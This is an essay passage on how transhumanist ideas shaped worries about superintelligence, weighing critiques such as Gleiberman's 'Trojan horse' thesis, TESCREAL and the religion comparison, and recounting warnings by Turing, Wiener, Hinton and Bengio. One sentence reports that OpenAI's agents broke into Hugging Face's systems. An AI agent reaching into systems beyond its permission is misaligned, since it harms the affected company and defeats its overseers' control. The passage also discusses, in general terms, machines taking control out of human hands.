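The word "superintelligence" has had a similar history. Mark Zuckerberg used it in the name of a Meta division in the summer of 2025 and promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help with their own goals. A world in which everyone had a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be very strange. The Future of Life Institute used the word in its original sense in October 2025, when it published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The signatories included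 Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist.

The US government followed in September 2026. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, the kind of measures large banks already have. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days later he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

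An American president can use Bostrom's term without accepting his argument. The accord's reported contents would suit a company worried about hackers or lawsuits just as well as one worried about extinction. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that July, which is a simpler explanation for the accord than the influence of two decades of philosophy.

Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States said both sides had agreed on the term. Chinese officials said they valued Washington's use of it, but their own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

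## The dispute over what the transhumanist origins show

Terms that enthusiasts once used on a mailing list now appear in agreements between governments. Some critics think that transhumanists adopted the language of safety to get their technologies accepted. Others trace the effort to build general AI back to eugenics, or compare it to a religion. These are partly historical claims that documents can confirm or refute, but the documents provide much less evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

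### Safety as a strategy

In *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, Gleiberman (2023) calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, the Extropians' open enthusiasm had become an embarrassment by the late 1990s. Other transhumanists began to present their technologies as a way of saving lives, and then found that warning about the technologies worked even better. She argues that people who announce the dangers of their own project look responsible and get to lead the discussion of what to do about them, a tactic she calls inoculation.

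She finds many examples of salesmanship. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else, and presented smarter-than-human AI as a direct solution to cancer, AIDS and world hunger. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, argued in 2006 that curing ageing would add more healthy years to people's lives than feeding the starving. Effective altruists later used the same kind of calculation to compare charities.

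Her main document on strategy is *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002) by James Hughes, a sociologist who sat on the executive committee of the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes advised the movement to drop its hostility to government, because only publicly accountable regulation would "reassure skittish publics". He pointed out that trade unions are less likely to oppose automation when their members can count on retraining and a social safety net. He therefore expected regulation to slow innovation at first but help it in the long run.

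In April 2001, Hughes told the Extropian list in *Why democratic transhumanism* that showing how society could regulate new technologies would reassure the public. Hanson replied by defending the libertarians' long-term political goals, which Hughes had dismissed as a distraction.

The text shows that one officer of the association, Hughes, wanted safety rules partly because they would help the technology, but not that he thought the dangers were invented. Aircraft makers likewise support safety rules partly because frightened people don't fly, yet the danger of a crash is real. Hughes's advice was mostly about regulation, fair access and democratic politics, and he did not propose using the fear of extinction to win support.

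The dates are a bigger problem for Gleiberman, because the warnings came before the strategy that is supposed to explain them. Hughes finished this version in March 2002. The association's 1999 declaration had already said that it would be tragic if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. Vinge had named extinction as a possible outcome in 1993, and Yudkowsky had published a book-length plan for Friendly AI in 2001.

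Gleiberman is more convincing when she shows how little the goals changed. She compares the Extropians' aims with the projects that the FTX Future Fund, a charity set up with cryptocurrency money, wanted to pay for in 2022, and finds a striking overlap. She also quotes Nate Soares, who wrote in 2018 that never building general AI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. But someone who kept his old hopes and acquired a new fear would write the same thing, so this continuity is not evidence of a pretext.

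A better test is a case where promoting the technology and preventing a disaster require opposite actions. Gleiberman reported that effective altruists thought it wrong-headed to ban superintelligent AI, but in 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky called for an international ban. They may still want superintelligence eventually, but people using safety as a cover for building it would hardly campaign to stop everyone from doing so.

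Her claims about the effects of safety funding do not depend on anyone's motives. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million as part of its work on AI risk, and OpenAI later released ChatGPT and set off an industry-wide race. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley researcher who had received safety grants, co-founded a company that makes warehouse robots. Safety researchers also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned language models into usable products. Nobody knows how fast AI would have progressed without this money and work, but some of it clearly helped the companies build the technology the donors feared.

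### The TESCREAL bundle and eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here mainly means the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's hope that minds will merge with machines and spread through the universe, and rationalism means the community around LessWrong. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of language models. Torres once belonged to the longtermist movement and is now one of its harshest critics.

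In an April 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argued that the ideals behind much of the race to build general AI are rooted in "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents the article as an explanation of how general AI became a dominant goal. The thesis is therefore mainly about why people want to build general AI, and only indirectly about what it would do.

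*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their history as two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments and reformers tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. In the second, parents would use genetic technology to choose their children's traits. Julian Huxley connects the two, since he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, shortly after publishing his essay on transhumanism.

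Later transhumanist writing also has real connections to eugenics. In "Existential Risks", Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures" among the ways humanity might fail to become posthuman, meaning that people with less intellectual achievement might have more children until the species became less intelligent. He expected genetic engineering to arrive long before then. In 2014 he and Carl Shulman estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos by genetic prediction might raise a child's IQ by about 11 points. Bostrom and Shulman did not propose forcing anyone, which is the main difference from the sterilisation laws. But both papers treat the inherited intelligence of a population as something to protect or raise, which was the eugenicists' central concern.

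Critics also cite an e-mail that Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in 1996, when he was a student. Discussing blunt and offensive ways of speaking, he gave as an example the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people, said he believed it, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. In January 2023, after learning that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing messages, he published the e-mail with an apology. He called it disgusting, said it did not represent his views then or now, and noted that he had apologised on the list within a day. Some readers objected that the new apology left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Oxford condemned the views in the e-mail and opened an investigation. According to Bostrom, the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

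The movement had faced the issue publicly in 2000, when Hughes revealed that a neo-Nazi website had joined a ring of linked transhumanist sites. Some participants sympathised with the website's attacks on political correctness, although most abhorred its Nazism. The ring's owner closed it rather than expel the site, and a successor ring banned racist material. In February 2002 the World Transhumanist Association, the movement's main organisation, declared doctrines of racial supremacy incompatible with transhumanism.

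Gebru and Torres go further and argue that AI systems harm marginalised groups because of these origins. Gebru's own best-known research points to a simpler cause. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Nobody had built them in pursuit of general AI, and unrepresentative data was enough to explain much of the difference.

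The same study supports the 2024 article's advice to build systems for defined tasks so that people can develop safety procedures for them. Gebru and Buolamwini could measure the errors because the programs had one task with right and wrong answers. A system meant to do everything has no definite list of things to test. Many people who fear superintelligence would also prefer narrow tools, though they argue for them differently.

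A shared ancestry proves very little by itself. Anita Say Chan's *Predatory Data* (2025), which she discussed with Torres and Gebru at a Data & Society event, connects the eugenicists' methods of prediction to today's data industry. But Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered correlation and regression. Researchers use both statistical methods to detect discrimination, and the methods' origins don't make the results any less reliable.

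### One movement or several

Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, answered an earlier version of the thesis in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023). They argued that the critics had treated a complicated set of philosophies as a single thing and blamed it on a Silicon Valley cabal. They also wanted the political left to develop its own hopes for technology, and made that case again in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative.

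The charge of conspiracy theory is too strong. These movements plainly share members, funders and ideas, and one can point that out without alleging a secret plan. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would each fit most of the seven labels. The bundle is a fairly accurate account of how the people and institutions are related, though cosmism fits least well.

The TESCREAL label does much worse as a description of one ideology, because the people it covers disagree about whether to build general AI. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reported that the investor Marc Andreessen had called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. That October, Andreessen published a manifesto in which he listed "existential risk" among enemy ideas and argued that slowing AI would cause deaths. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants governments to be ready to bomb data centres. Torres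 regards this as a family quarrel between people who share a dream of utopia and differ about how risky the path to it is, but that risk is exactly what anyone deciding whether to allow general AI has to judge.

Taillandier (2021) gives a more precise account of the disagreements in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*. She studied mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence, and found three partly conflicting conceptions of the posthuman future. In the one she calls Promethean, individuals use technology to gain unlimited freedom over themselves. In the spontaneous future, the market brings together knowledge that no planner could have. In the scalar future, rational calculation adds up everyone's interests over the long run.

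Taillandier's categories help to explain why Extropians and longtermists could start from the same hopes and end with opposite policies. Someone who trusts markets to discover the future will see a central plan for AI as the danger, whereas someone who adds up the interests of everyone who might ever live will give great weight to even a small risk of extinction. Taillandier places all three futures within attempts to rethink liberalism after the Second World War, while Gebru and Torres emphasise a different ancestry.

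Transhumanists have also disagreed about the movement's intellectual origins. Bostrom traced it to the rational humanism of Francis Bacon, Newton, Locke, Kant and others. When Hughes described its roots as anarcho-capitalist, a reply on the Extropian list, *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, said that one could just as well call them technocratic communist. Some of the academic history also comes from people close to the movement. Elise Bohan, who wrote her doctoral thesis on the history of transhumanism, later worked at Bostrom's institute. Writers who want a flattering or embarrassing predecessor can usually find one, which is a reason to ask how much that predecessor influenced later arguments.

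### From "if" to "then"

Writing about the ethics of nanotechnology in 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a mistake that people can make whatever their intellectual origins. He noticed that authors would suppose that *if* some technology became possible, it would have certain consequences. They would *then* discuss what society must do about those consequences, as though the technology were already possible. Nordmann thought that such imagined futures took attention away from the present. Gleiberman applies Nordmann's objection to Bostrom.

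People can act on an "if" without treating it as a certainty. A homeowner whose house has a one-in-300 chance of burning down in a given year buys insurance without believing that it will burn. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that machines might exceed human intelligence within fifty years, and that this was "a possibility that merits serious attention". Gleiberman paraphrases him as saying that people should plan as if it will happen, which adds the leap that Nordmann warned against and that Bostrom did not make in the original.

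Nordmann's objection is stronger against long scenarios. Suppose a story about an AI disaster needs six things to happen, one after another. If each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a 26% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the whole story has a 1.6% chance. A vivid story makes it easy to forget that these probabilities multiply. But this calculation gives the probability of only one story, and a disaster could also happen in ways that nobody has described.

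In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to present problems, using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks from AI made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about research grants or legislators' time, which are more obviously limited.

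*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba 2025, reposted February 2026) repeats much of Nordmann's complaint in harsher terms. Grba argues that science fiction, religious longing, weak scholarship and business interests all feed speculation about AI. He rightly points out that people's interests conflict, so aligning a machine with "human values" leaves open whose values it should follow. His main criticism of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is less accurate. He objects that nothing would lead a program to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom treats control only as a means to other goals. Grba also says that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would come about, although the book describes several routes.

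### The comparison with religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest comparison with prophecy in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that the work of writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil follows the same pattern as ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a transformed one to replace it soon, and hope to live there in new and better bodies, which for Moravec and Kurzweil are machines.

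Some transhumanists noticed the resemblance themselves. In 2002 Hughes called the Singularity "a vision of techno-Rapture" and thought it appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. He added that, unlike other millenarian beliefs, it rested on rational argument about measurable trends.

The argument that AI is dangerous shares some of this pattern but not all of it.

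| | Christian apocalypse | The hoped-for Singularity | The danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the present world | God | Superintelligence | A machine with the wrong goals |
| What follows | A new heaven and earth | Long life and uploaded minds | Possibly nothing |
| Who benefits | The faithful | People who live to see it | Nobody, if it goes wrong |
| What people can do | Repent and wait | Speed it up or wait | Prevent it |

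Resemblance to a religious story does not make a claim false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". Some astronomers disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In the mid-1960s, radio astronomers found the faint radiation that a hot early universe would have left behind, and most physicists accepted the Big Bang. An objection based on religious ancestry could also be made to the critics' own ideas. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their talk of millenarianism to twentieth-century theological debates.

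A more useful comparison is how people treat failed predictions. Prophets often move the date and keep the belief. The dates that Good and the young Yudkowsky gave have both passed. In a poll of Extropians in early 2002, the average respondent expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June of that year, but the respondents could not have had it in mind. These misses should lower trust in dates from the same people. They are weaker evidence about whether such a machine would be dangerous, because it could arrive later than predicted and still be dangerous.

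Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, is more interested in who profits. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes an ideology of technological salvation that promises an escape from death and earthly limits and gives technology billionaires a noble reason to keep expanding. He argues that science does not support many of its promises. Mars, for example, would be a very poor refuge because it has toxic soil, almost no air and dangerous radiation.

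Becker's objections to space settlement weaken the moral arguments that depend on enormous future populations, such as the one in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", but they offer much less reassurance about the danger AI poses to people alive today. He also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing, which is relevant to how fast the danger might develop.

### When an origin counts against a belief

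The origin of a belief sometimes matters in judging it, although philosophers usually warn against relying on origins and call doing so the genetic fallacy. A thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is no evidence that the room is at 20 degrees, even when it happens to be right. Likewise, a belief's origin undermines the evidence from people's agreement if they would have held the belief whether or not it was true.

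Suppose that someone gives AI a 5% chance of being catastrophic, and then learns that a respected scientist is alarmed. If the scientist is four times as likely to become alarmed when the danger is real as when it is not, the estimate should rise to about 17%. A second such scientist who reached the same view independently should raise it to about 46%, but one who only copied the first should leave it at 17%. If both would have been alarmed whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 5%. It should not fall below 5%, because their alarm would not be evidence that AI is safe.

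For a small movement, the answer depends on which belief is in question.

| Claim | Would transhumanists have believed it anyway? | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can reach human level | Probably; few sceptics joined | Human brains exist, and AI has improved greatly |
| They will do so soon | Quite possibly; many hoped to live to see it | Measured progress since 2012, though forecasts still vary widely |
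| Great intelligence does not guarantee good goals | No; Yudkowsky and others wanted the opposite to be true | Anyone can check the argument |
| A posthuman future would be enormously valuable | Yes; this belief defined the movement | Little, since it is mostly a judgement about values |

If people's hope that AI would save them from death shaped their predictions, the predicted dates should tend to fall just within their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked 95 predictions in 2012 and found no sign of this pattern. They did find a different bias. More than a third of the forecasters, young and old, expected AI in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute and Sotala was connected with Yudkowsky's, so they were not outsiders, but their result reflected poorly on forecasters.

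Selection within the community also worked differently at different times. The Extropians' shared confidence that human-level AI would come is poor evidence that it will, because their mailing list tended to attract people who already believed it. But the group favored optimism. Hughes reported that subscribers usually dismissed talk of catastrophe, either as easy to remedy or as an acceptable risk. Members who came to fear AI were going against the group, so the selection that brought people to the list does not explain their fear.

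By the 2010s, institutes and donors were paying people to work on the danger. A young researcher who stopped believing in it might lose a salary and a circle of friends. Agreement from people who joined for those benefits is therefore weaker evidence than Yudkowsky's change of mind, which went against years of his own work. His change of mind is also ambiguous evidence, since it kept him at the centre of what he saw as the most important project in the world.

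### Warnings from outside the movement

The worry is also older than the movement. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He had in mind Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants destroy their machines for fear that they will evolve beyond humans. In a BBC talk the same year, he mentioned keeping machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments.

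Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came to the problem from engineering. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns automatically, which led him to study how machines pursue a goal by correcting their errors. In *Science* in 1960, he warned that if people could not interfere with a fast machine once it had started, they had better be sure that its purpose was the one they really wanted. One of his examples was a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that had learned to play draughts better than Samuel could. Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out the intentions of the people who program it.

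Wiener's warning contains the core of the later argument but does not depend on immortality, uploading or settling the galaxy. His warning applies even if the machine has no will, as long as its goal differs from what people want and it acts too fast for them to correct it. This shows that a person can arrive at the worry without transhumanist hopes. But neither Wiener nor Turing had a dangerous machine to study, so although they reached the argument independently, they offer no independent data to support it.

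Good had worked with Turing, and Vinge quoted Good, so the transhumanist movement did not come up with the idea independently. Counting Turing, Good, Vinge and Bostrom as four independent sources would exaggerate the evidence.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are more valuable witnesses, because both had spent their careers building the technology and had professional reasons to think well of it. Both had already met the argument and carried on with their work, Hinton after talking with Bostrom and Bengio after reading Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). They later changed their minds because of what the machines could do. In 2023, after seeing the abilities of the new language models, Bengio cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and twenty years.

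Yann LeCun was not alarmed by the same systems. He thinks that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence and that engineers will be able to make better systems safe once they understand them. He disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about how capable these systems will become and how well people will be able to control them. None of the three belonged to the transhumanist movement, so their disagreement cannot come from it.
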